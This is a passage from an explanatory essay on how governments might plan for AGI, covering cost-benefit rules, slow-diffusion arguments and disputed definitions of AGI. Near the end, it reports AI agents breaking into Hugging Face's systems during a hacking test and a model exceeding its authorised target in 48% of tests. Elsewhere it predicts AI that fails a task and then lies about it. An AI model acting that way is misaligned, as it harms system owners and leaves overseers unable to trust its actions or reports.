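A weakness of the decision rule is that a large enough loss, L, can justify spending on a very unlikely event. If L is $1,000 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the break-even chance in the example falls from 9.4% to 0.01%. Anyone who wants money for a measure can therefore strengthen their case by describing a worse catastrophe. A government can protect itself by ignoring very small probabilities or by capping the loss it enters in the calculation.

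The case for preparing doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once compared worries about superintelligence to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence makes belief the better bet. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, replies that the comparison fails if the chance is more than tiny. A forecast of 13% within ten years is more than tiny, since it is about the chance of losing one round of Russian roulette with an eight-chamber revolver.

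AGI is less likely to kill everyone than it is to arrive, so the objection has more force when applied to the risk of extinction. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tests it with ordinary economics in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death. Jones gives no weight to future generations, so his result does not depend on trillions of people who might one day exist.

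How much of that money a country should actually spend depends on whether spending works. Jones offers an approximation for the best share of GDP to spend each year:

s ≈ φ · δ · V − 1 / (ξ · T)

In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction, δ, is 1%, and spending could remove at most half of it, so φ is 0.5. V, the value of the remaining life a person stands to lose, is about 120 years of consumption. T, the time before the danger arrives, is ten years. ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate, is one half. The first term is then 60% and the second is 20%, and subtracting the second from the first gives 40% of GDP. He notes that the approximation fails for a number this large. His full model gives 15.8%, or 8.3% if the risk is half as large.

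These sums are very large. The United States lost about 4% of GDP in its response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. But ξ, which has much the same role in Jones's model as r has in the decision rule, is so poorly known that he tries every value from 0 to 0.99. If a year's GDP would remove less than about a sixth of the removable risk, the optimal spending under the formula is zero, even though the risk is still 1%. Jones finds that spending is a mistake when the risk is low and the available methods are ineffective.

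*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method. It finds that if the risk of catastrophe is about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. This estimate assumes that the payment guarantees a good outcome. No available policy guarantees one, so the figure is better read as the most that complete safety could be worth.

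Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probabilities themselves. In a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they argue that insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but there is no past record or precise model of AI catastrophe to work from. Estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

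The AI Futures Project replies that the same is true of nuclear war, which governments do prepare for. Two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The project also recalls that in March 2020 some people thought Covid-19 was too speculative to worry about, because nobody had yet shown that it would spread outside China as it had in Wuhan. It warns that people who are very uncertain can end up acting as if they were certain of safety.

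Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such estimates can't support a calculation to the nearest percentage point. But a government that refuses to estimate the chance of AGI still has to decide whether to adopt the measure in the example. If it accepts the other figures and rejects the measure, it is acting as though the chance were below 9.4%. It only has to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure.

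### Rules that come too early

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a different problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, such as screening job applicants. A chatbot has no single intended use, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. They could do this because they already had a bill to amend, which is a point in favour of starting early. But if the draft had quickly become law, Europe would have had detailed rules for particular uses and none written for general-purpose models.

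In the decision rule, a poorly targeted law has a small r and a large D, and can do harm even if AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restricting who may have powerful models, which might help contain a superintelligence but would also concentrate the market in a few companies. Encouraging open models would have the opposite effects. The AI Futures Project responds that most real proposals apply to large companies or to treaties between countries, and often exempt open projects.

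The second half of Collingridge's dilemma is a reason not to wait. Once hospitals and banks have rebuilt their work around AI systems, a government will find it hard to remove those systems, whatever it learns about them. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that delaying adoption of a transformative technology can be best when the damage would be irreversible.

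The dilemma is therefore a reason to prefer measures that are easy to change. Suppose a rule would do $30 billion of harm if AGI didn't arrive, which puts its break-even chance at 40%. An expiry date might reduce that harm to $3 billion, because legislators would let a useless rule lapse. Even if the expiry date made the rule less effective and cut r from 5% to 4%, the break-even chance would fall to about 12%. However, companies can also lobby to let a useful rule lapse.

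### Effort taken from surer problems

Money spent on AGI can't be spent on problems that are already hurting people. The rule can account for this if C includes what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. Suppose the government could spend its $2 billion on a vaccination programme worth $6 billion. C is then $6 billion, and the break-even chance rises from 9.4% to 17%. If the forecast is 13%, which is below break-even, the government should fund the vaccination programme instead.

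This objection is sound whenever the alternative is that good, but it has little bearing on how much society should spend on AGI in total. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites estimates that about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and that about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) in 2022. Spending has grown since, but sums of that size could hardly have left public health short of money. The AI Futures Project says that at major AI research conferences, papers on problems such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one.

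Attention is scarcer than money. A parliament may pass only one large technology bill in a session, and a minister who spends the autumn on superintelligence isn't spending it on fraud. The trade-off is smaller when one measure serves both purposes. A team that can examine advanced models for dangerous abilities can also examine a benefits agency's software for bias, although it can't do both at once.

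### Planning for early or late arrival

A government that decides to prepare still has to choose which arrival date to prepare for. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) observed that researchers had put a lot of effort into estimating when advanced AI would arrive, but apparently much less into studying how the date would affect the risk.

A common argument is that planners should prepare for early arrival first. If AGI comes in 2029, only the people working now can prepare for it, and they have three years. If it comes in 2050, another generation will have time to prepare and will know far more about AGI. On this view, the work most likely to matter today is emergency plans, better security at AI companies and tests for existing models.

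Some preparations can't be hurried. It takes a decade or more to train a generation of specialists, negotiate and test a treaty, or build an agency that people trust. The AI Futures Project, which expects AGI soon, argues for long preparation even if AGI is 25 or 100 years away. People now wish that earlier governments had built more nuclear power stations and houses, borrowed less, and protected antibiotics from overuse. These examples are hand-picked, since preparations that turned out to be pointless tend to be forgotten, but they show that a problem can need work long before it feels urgent.

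In an illustrative comparison, an emergency programme would avert 3% of a $1 trillion loss if AGI arrived within 10 years, and nothing if it arrived later, because its methods would be out of date. A programme of training and institution-building would cost the same and avert 5%, but only if AGI arrived between years 10 and 20.

| Median forecast for AGI | Chance within 10 years | Chance in years 10–20 | Emergency programme averts | Slow programme averts |
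|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years away | 24% | 26% | $7 billion | $13 billion |
| 5 years away | 76% | 16% | $23 billion | $8 billion |

The figures assume the lognormal curve used earlier for forecasts, with a log standard deviation of 1. Someone who expects AGI in 20 years should fund the slow programme first, while someone who expects it in five should start with the emergency programme. Since both programmes would cost little compared with the harm they would avert, either person would normally want some of each. The choice becomes difficult only when the same few experts have to run both.

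### Measures that are worth taking either way

A low-regret measure is a step worth taking whether or not AGI comes soon, so it must pass the rule at both p = 0 and p = 1. If AGI never comes (p = 0), the measure must bring other benefits greater than C, which makes D negative. If AGI does come (p = 1), it must avert losses greater than C. A measure that meets both conditions is worth taking at every probability in between, so people who disagree about timelines can all support it.

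*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists such measures. It was written by two groups who disagree about almost everything beyond the next few years. Three of the *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

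They agreed that AI developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should examine models during and after training, and that governments should protect whistleblowers. They wanted governments to employ people who understand the technology. They also agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres, and that everyone should treat any AI system as possibly misaligned, because companies can't yet ensure that these systems will do what the companies intend.

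Government expertise is one example of why both groups could sign. If AGI comes soon, officials who can test a model may notice a dangerous ability before its release. If AI remains an ordinary technology, the same officials can stop a ministry from buying software that doesn't work. An October 2024 op-ed in Time similarly argued that disclosure to government and security against theft would be sensible even if AGI were impossible.

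The groups even agreed that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, partly because defenders can use it against cyberattacks. They also agreed that secret, rapid improvement of AI inside a company would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that this would lead to superintelligence, but they wanted governments to watch for it.

The label "low-regret" can still make a policy sound better than it is. An audit that costs a large company very little might delay a small one by months, and a whistleblower law has no benefit if nobody has anything to report. Supporters should have to say what benefit a policy would bring if AGI doesn't arrive and estimate its size, as they would for any other public spending.

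Vaguer proposals are also easier to agree on. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs a way of living with AI that lets people keep meaningful control of their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to achieve this. Few people would oppose either aim, but neither is specific enough for a government to budget for.

The AI Futures Project supports the shared measures but expects hard choices to remain, for example between safety and economic growth. If all the low-regret measures together averted 5% of a trillion-dollar loss, $950 billion would still be at risk, and a government could reduce that amount only with measures it might regret.

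## The objection that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies

These calculations all assume that the losses begin when AGI arrives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect very little to change at that point. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, however quickly laboratories improve it, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work.

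Suppose AGI arrives in 2031 and eventually moves 150 billion of national income from wages to profits, as in the earlier example of the finance ministry. If the shift takes five years, the ministry loses the full 30 billion, or 11% of its revenue, in 2036. If it takes 30 years at an even pace, only a sixth of the shift has happened by 2036, and the ministry loses 5 billion, or just under 2%. A ten-year budget could absorb that without a new tax system, but the ministry would still face the whole loss within the 40 years that its pension rules bind it.

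### Invention, products, adoption and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider growth in use, which may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. A better model is progress in invention, but each later stage has its own limits on how fast it can go.

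The objection's main historical example is electricity. Paul David, an economic historian, showed that electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They had to discover all this by experiment.

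"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. It cites an earlier review of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems used simple, decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that tests don't catch. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it partly relied on doctors having already spotted the problem.

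Self-driving cars improved in much the same way as AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. This process took a few hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for the cars, because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of testing.

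A "normal" technology can still be important. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they stress that the word does not mean mundane or predictable. They describe slow transformation as the median outcome and have not tried to put probabilities on the alternatives, but planners need to know how likely a much faster transformation is.

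### Resilience instead of a date

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the capacity to limit the damage from a shock and adapt to it, whenever the shock comes. Most of their proposals are low-regret measures. They reject "nonproliferation", or limiting who can have powerful AI, because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think nonproliferation would make society more fragile, since most software could come to depend on one or two models. A single flaw could then affect all of that software, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

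They acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as releasing open models and dividing power among several regulators, could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. A government could change course on regulators by amending the law, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

### Why AGI would not be a milestone

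In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion would be unmistakable and its effects immediate. They think AGI will have neither property, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

They don't expect sudden mass unemployment. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do, so the work that counts as economically valuable keeps changing. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it has done it.

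Kapoor and Narayanan also separate what a system can do, its capability, from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. An AI system might have all the knowledge of a medical researcher, for example, but it could not do the researcher's job unless society let it run large experiments on people. They expect commercial incentives and regulation to keep people in charge, because badly supervised AI makes expensive mistakes.

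This is partly a forecast about human choices, and companies or countries in a race may choose badly. "AI as Normal Technology" says that regulation has ended many such races, including in meatpacking and aviation. But it leaves out military AI, where a government would feel the most pressure to give AI more power.

They make an exception for AI systems that improve themselves without limit, because the effects could be abrupt even if most of the economy adopted the results slowly. They therefore want early-warning systems for recursive self-improvement, which they consider a separate question from whether anyone has built AGI.

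### How bottlenecks limit a faster process

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much a few slow steps can hold back a process. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose a process takes ten weeks and AI does seven weeks of the work instantly. The other three weeks remain, so the process runs about 3.3 times as fast, and making the AI faster would not raise that figure.

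| Share of work automated | AI 5 times as fast | AI 10 times as fast | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 9.2 | 100 |

The last column shows why a company whose programmers work far faster may release products only slightly sooner, which supports the objection. But it also shows that going from 90% to 99% automation raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times, so a process that has barely accelerated for years could suddenly accelerate a great deal. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the last steps will always need people.

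The formula could also explain the mismatch at Anthropic, where employees said AI made them about 12 times as productive while METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast. A 12-fold gain on 55% of the work would double the overall speed, though nobody has shown that this is what happened.

The formula assumes the process stays the same, but firms can drop a slow step or run several projects at once so that fewer people wait. Factory owners did something similar when they redesigned their buildings around electricity.

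### What the adoption figures show

By most measures, people have adopted AI quickly. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. But the number of users is only weak evidence of how much they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated the gain in labour productivity at less than one percentage point. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults after three years, but this doesn't show that AI is spreading faster, because computers were expensive and many chatbots are free.

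Counts of firms that use AI also don't measure how much each firm uses it. A firm that uses AI once a week counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

The best evidence about bottlenecks comes from programming, where AI is strongest. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined records of the developers' activity and AI use, then compared developers who started using an AI tool with similar developers who had not (a matched event study). Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

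Much of the gain in coding activity did not reach other people. Developers whose coding activity rose by 180% started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study. The study also found moderately more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

| Stage | Change with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Coding activity | Up to 180% more |
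| Projects | 50% more |
| Releases | 30% more |
| Total use of apps | No increase |

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. A common formula for output Y from AI-assisted coding A and other human effort H, with an elasticity of 0.25, is:

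Y = (0.5 · A⁻³ + 0.5 · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The equal weights are an illustrative assumption. If both inputs start at 1 and A rises by 180% to 2.8, output rises to 1.24, and even unlimited coding would raise it only to 1.26. The predicted gain of 24% is close to the 30% rise in releases, so strong dependence on human effort could account for most of the gap.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions, using more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' quarterly output of online code by only 3.6%.

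Both studies predate the newest agents. A matched comparison also can't fully rule out that developers start using AI just when they have more to do, which would make the gains in coding look too large. But the gains shrink too sharply from code to use for either problem to explain easily. This is good evidence that bottlenecks were limiting the benefits of AI in early 2026, but weaker evidence about 2036. In the account of electricity behind this objection, output stays low until organisations change and then rises, so today's modest gains don't set a limit on later ones.

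### Where there is little adoption to wait for

AI companies use the technology they invent. Anthropic or OpenAI can put a better research agent to work on the day it is ready, without a sales team or a change in the law. So we can learn little about recursive self-improvement from the history of electricity. The argument from bottlenecks still applies, because research also needs experiments, computing power and good judgement.

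Narayanan used this argument in a September 2026 note about a chart in which Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work. He argued that automating tasks does not automate the whole process, and that automating the process does not necessarily speed up progress. He pointed out that many software teams already had AI write almost all their code but still needed people. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify, and people to do the work in between, which is essential but hard to formalise.

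He also doubts that science advances faster when researchers are more productive. By most measures, collective scientific progress has slowed while individual researchers have produced more. AI could make this worse because everyone uses similar models and may end up with similar ideas.

Other sceptics have tried to measure how much AI contributes to its own improvement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that this contribution would have to be five to ten times stronger before the process could sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. Noah Smith reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

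The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. In a passage Smith quotes, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly became very good, where a system can find many overlooked improvements through persistence. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic gives his argument some support, but it doesn't show that AI is about to take over the last steps humans still do.

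Security is the other area where slow adoption offers little protection. A criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's computers even if the hospital has not adopted AI itself. Williams notes that in 2026 AI systems found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the labour market but thinks such dangers justify extraordinary restrictions on what AI companies may release.

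Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), conceding that an attacker can skip slow organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Programs that search for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone could download them, yet they became standard defensive tools because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that such changes go smoothly, since 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines in the early years of the internet.

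They argue that restrictions could gain only a few months, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. They want governments to use that time to find and fix weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. They admit that governments have been slow to do any of this. Securing thousands of hospitals could take years, so their own advice is a reason to begin well before anyone knows when the most dangerous models will arrive.

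### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

AI may be able to do some of the work of its own adoption, whereas factories that switched to electricity needed people to rewire them. An agent can already write the software that connects it to a company's records. If it could also learn the company's habits as a new employee does, the company might not need to reorganise around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations may be slow to adopt current AI systems, because much of what an organisation knows is not written down and firms may refuse to share sensitive data. Each sector, and sometimes each company, may therefore have to go through its own trial and error. Even a product that is free and instantly available does not help people until they change their habits.

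Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, largely accepts this about the models of 2026. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls it naive to conclude that GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because such models lack basic learning abilities. He has argued for a year and a half that this limits their usefulness. People who expect fast change can therefore explain today's adoption figures in the same way as people who expect slow change. The two groups disagree about how long it will take to build systems that learn on the job, and figures about current products can't settle that.

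### What the two camps agreed

In the November 2025 joint statement in Asterisk, which also produced the list of shared policies, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* put the boundary in about the same place. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt to new situations, work by itself and coordinate at least as well as the best people, while being faster and cheaper. Until then, people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to switch to other tasks, and each automated step in research will expose another bottleneck.

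They also agreed that things would not be normal if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years. Such a system would be better than people at moving to new tasks, so workers could no longer escape automation by changing jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor said their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think a laboratory can't build strong AGI by itself and AI would have to develop through long use in the real world, which would slow it down.

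The agreement grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. All five signatories thought that AI could match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but that in 2029 it might still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris and then lie about it. They agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet.

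GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, one of the tests they named, fit their prediction about benchmarks. But they also expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that AI would not be discovering new science independently at the start of that year. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project thought a similar milestone might well come before 2028, and AI had apparently solved a famous problem in mathematics. The near-term agreement is therefore weaker than it was.

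Narayanan has kept his framework but now states its limit more prominently. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended it "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still held that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In his September note he went further and called "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people involved, a better target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power. He thinks people could lose their influence over AI at that point.

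### Responsible scepticism

On November 22, 2026, the philosopher Dan Williams published a qualified defence of doubt. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" with three claims: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each claim predicts a direction of change, its speed and its scale.

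Williams favours what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly, doesn't dismiss it as fancy autocomplete, and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never reproduce. But the sceptic thinks the superintelligence perspective needs extraordinary evidence, because it predicts the largest and fastest change in human history. Williams counts Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker among these sceptics.

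He then says the sceptics' arguments show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and transformation more gradual than proponents expect. The best of them don't challenge the direction of change. This matters for planning because a slow transformation can still be enormous. In an interview, *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he expected a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution and much faster, though he was very uncertain about almost every part of it.

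People can agree that AI will bring a revolution and still disagree about how long it will take. Someone who expects the change over 40 years would write a very different budget from someone who expects it over four, so most ministries mainly need to know how fast it will come.

Williams also argues that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is conclusive, so sceptics must allow that the other side may be right, and that this should weigh heavily on collective decisions. Under the earlier rule for when to prepare, the illustrative measure was worth adopting if the chance of AGI by 2036 was above about 9.4%. If the loss occurs only when AGI also spreads quickly, the ministry has to multiply the chance of AGI by the chance of rapid spread. With the higher forecast of 34%, a sceptic who gives rapid spread one chance in five gets 6.8% and should reject the measure, but a sceptic who gives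 it one chance in three gets about 11% and should adopt it.

With the lower forecast of 13%, even a 50% chance of rapid spread gives a combined probability of only 6.5%. A ministry could therefore reasonably postpone an expensive tax reform on the grounds that AI may spread slowly. That is a much weaker reason to delay securing a hospital, because an attacker can use a new model within days of getting it.

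## The objections that AGI is undefined and that the idea serves its sellers

A planner needs to know what AGI is before asking how fast it will spread. Some critics think the term is too vague for planning, or even for research. A second objection, often from the same people, is that companies talk about AGI because it helps them raise money and escape regulation. These objections are separate, because a vague idea may not make anyone money, and a company can profit from a claim that is precise and true.

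### What goes wrong when nobody defines the goal

The most detailed case against the term is *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), written by 16 researchers at universities, companies and nonprofits. They deliberately offer no definition of their own. They describe six "traps" that lead researchers to choose poor goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each trap worse.

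The "illusion of consensus" occurs when people use the same word and wrongly assume they mean the same thing. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what a system can do, but the company reportedly agreed with Microsoft that it would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could pass the profit test with an excellent advertising business, while a system that outperformed people at most work could fail it if competition kept prices low.

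Vagueness also leads to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "supercharging bad science". If nobody has specified what would count as AGI, no experiment can show that a claim about it is false. They give the example of researchers who cited a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without showing that it corresponds to the human ability. They also complain that researchers often explore their data, find something interesting, and then present it as a hypothesis they had set out to test.

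The trap of "presuming value-neutrality" is treating a definition as purely technical when it contains a choice about what matters. Someone who defines AGI by economic value has decided that paid work matters most. A "goal lottery" occurs when luck or money decides which goals researchers adopt. For example, the field neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested in expert systems, which follow rules that people write. Neural networks took off in the 2010s partly because chips good at parallel processing happened to be available. The paper raises a similar concern about the ARC-AGI tests, because publicity encourages companies to chase the score.

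"Generality debt" is the work that developers can put off by promising that a system will do everything, such as deciding what it is for and how to test it. The name comes from technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for later when they take shortcuts. "Normalized exclusion" means that people affected by AI, and experts from other fields, have little say in its goals. The exclusion is worse because few universities can afford the computing power that the largest models need.

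The paper is about what researchers should pursue. Eryk Salvaggio, one of the 16, notes that 77% of respondents to the AAAI survey would rather prioritise systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly. But a government can prepare for AGI without pursuing it, just as a coastal town can plan for a flood it would prefer to avoid.

The illusion of consensus about what AGI means can still mislead planners. For example, a finance ministry that writes "we will review the tax system when AGI arrives" has not decided when to review it.

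### Three alleged fallacies

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, goes further and calls AGI an illusion. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Mueller, 2025) traces the idea to three mistakes. People assume a machine's intelligence can be general without limit. They attribute goals and a desire to survive to something people built. And they assume superior intelligence would give a machine unlimited power over physical resources and institutions. In a summary of his work, the university's Tess Malone stresses that AI cannot survive or act in the physical world on its own.

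These would all be mistakes, and some predictions of catastrophe rely on them, but the case for planning does not. A system could take over most office work without having unlimited intelligence or controlling any factories. The finance ministry would lose just as much revenue even if the software that replaced its taxpayers always followed instructions.

Even the argument about whether AI agents have goals matters less than it seems to, because an agent that broke into a hospital's computers would cause the same problem whether or not it wanted anything. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48%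 of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

An opinion piece on the technology site ITWeb objects to saying such systems have "gone rogue", because people gave them their permissions and supervised them badly. This is a good reason to hold the company responsible, and also a reason to prepare, since people will probably supervise other systems badly too.

Mueller prefers rules for each field, with doctors regulating medical AI and lawyers handling copyright. This should work well for harms that stay within one profession. But no profession is responsible for a model that can find security flaws in every hospital, or for AI research that suddenly accelerates inside one company.

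### Turning AGI into a score

An obvious reply to the charge of vagueness is to define AGI more precisely. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper divides this into ten abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that underlies most major IQ tests. Each ability contributes up to ten points to an AGI score, and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

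| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

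The profile is more useful to a planner than the total. A straight line through the two totals would reach 100% in early 2029, but both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, so there is no trend in that ability to extend. A system that was perfect at everything else would score 90% and still be unable to learn a new job the way an employee does.

How much one weakness should count is a matter of choice. The score is an ordinary average, so strength in mathematics can make up for a lack of memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that in people, an extreme deficit in one ability usually causes serious impairment, and proposes a family of averages that count weaknesses more heavily:

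M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Each x is the share of the points a system earns for one ability, and p sets how far its strengths can make up for its weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. When p is 0.5, it scores about 49%. As p approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten numbers. GPT-5 then scores zero, because one of the numbers is zero. The same test results can therefore place GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI or at zero, depending on the choice of p.

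Psychology can't settle whether AGI is undefined. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that even psychologists have no consensus on what intelligence is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that research on mental testing does define general intelligence, but that AI researchers have largely ignored this definition. Both can be right, because psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they can measure this tendency without agreeing on what causes it.

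Still, the definition is an improvement. Its signatories include Gary Marcus, who doubts AGI will come this decade, and Yoshua Bengio, who worries it may come soon. They can now disagree about when a system will score 100% instead of about what AGI means.

However, the score doesn't give the finance ministry what it needs. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it measures "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and doesn't directly predict automation. Software might replace most accountants while scoring badly on musical rhythm, which is tested as part of auditory processing. A system might also score 100% but be too expensive to use.

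Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the traps they describe, but they think the term would still encourage people to project utopias and disasters onto AI. They also argue for many specific goals over one grand one. That argument is more persuasive for a research field than for a planner, who can use a definition without making it anyone's goal.

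### Whether AGI already exists

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues claim that AGI is already here. The four work on philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science at the University of California San Diego, and they had discussed the question for a year, according to the university's Erika Johnson. They assume that people have general intelligence, even though nobody excels at everything, and that both a child and Einstein have it. They therefore think it would be unfair to demand perfection from a machine. They conclude that "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do, too".

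Chen and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, also dismiss the objection that these systems rarely act unless somebody gives them a task. They say that intelligence does not require autonomy. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter does require it, so a system could meet their definition but not OpenAI's.

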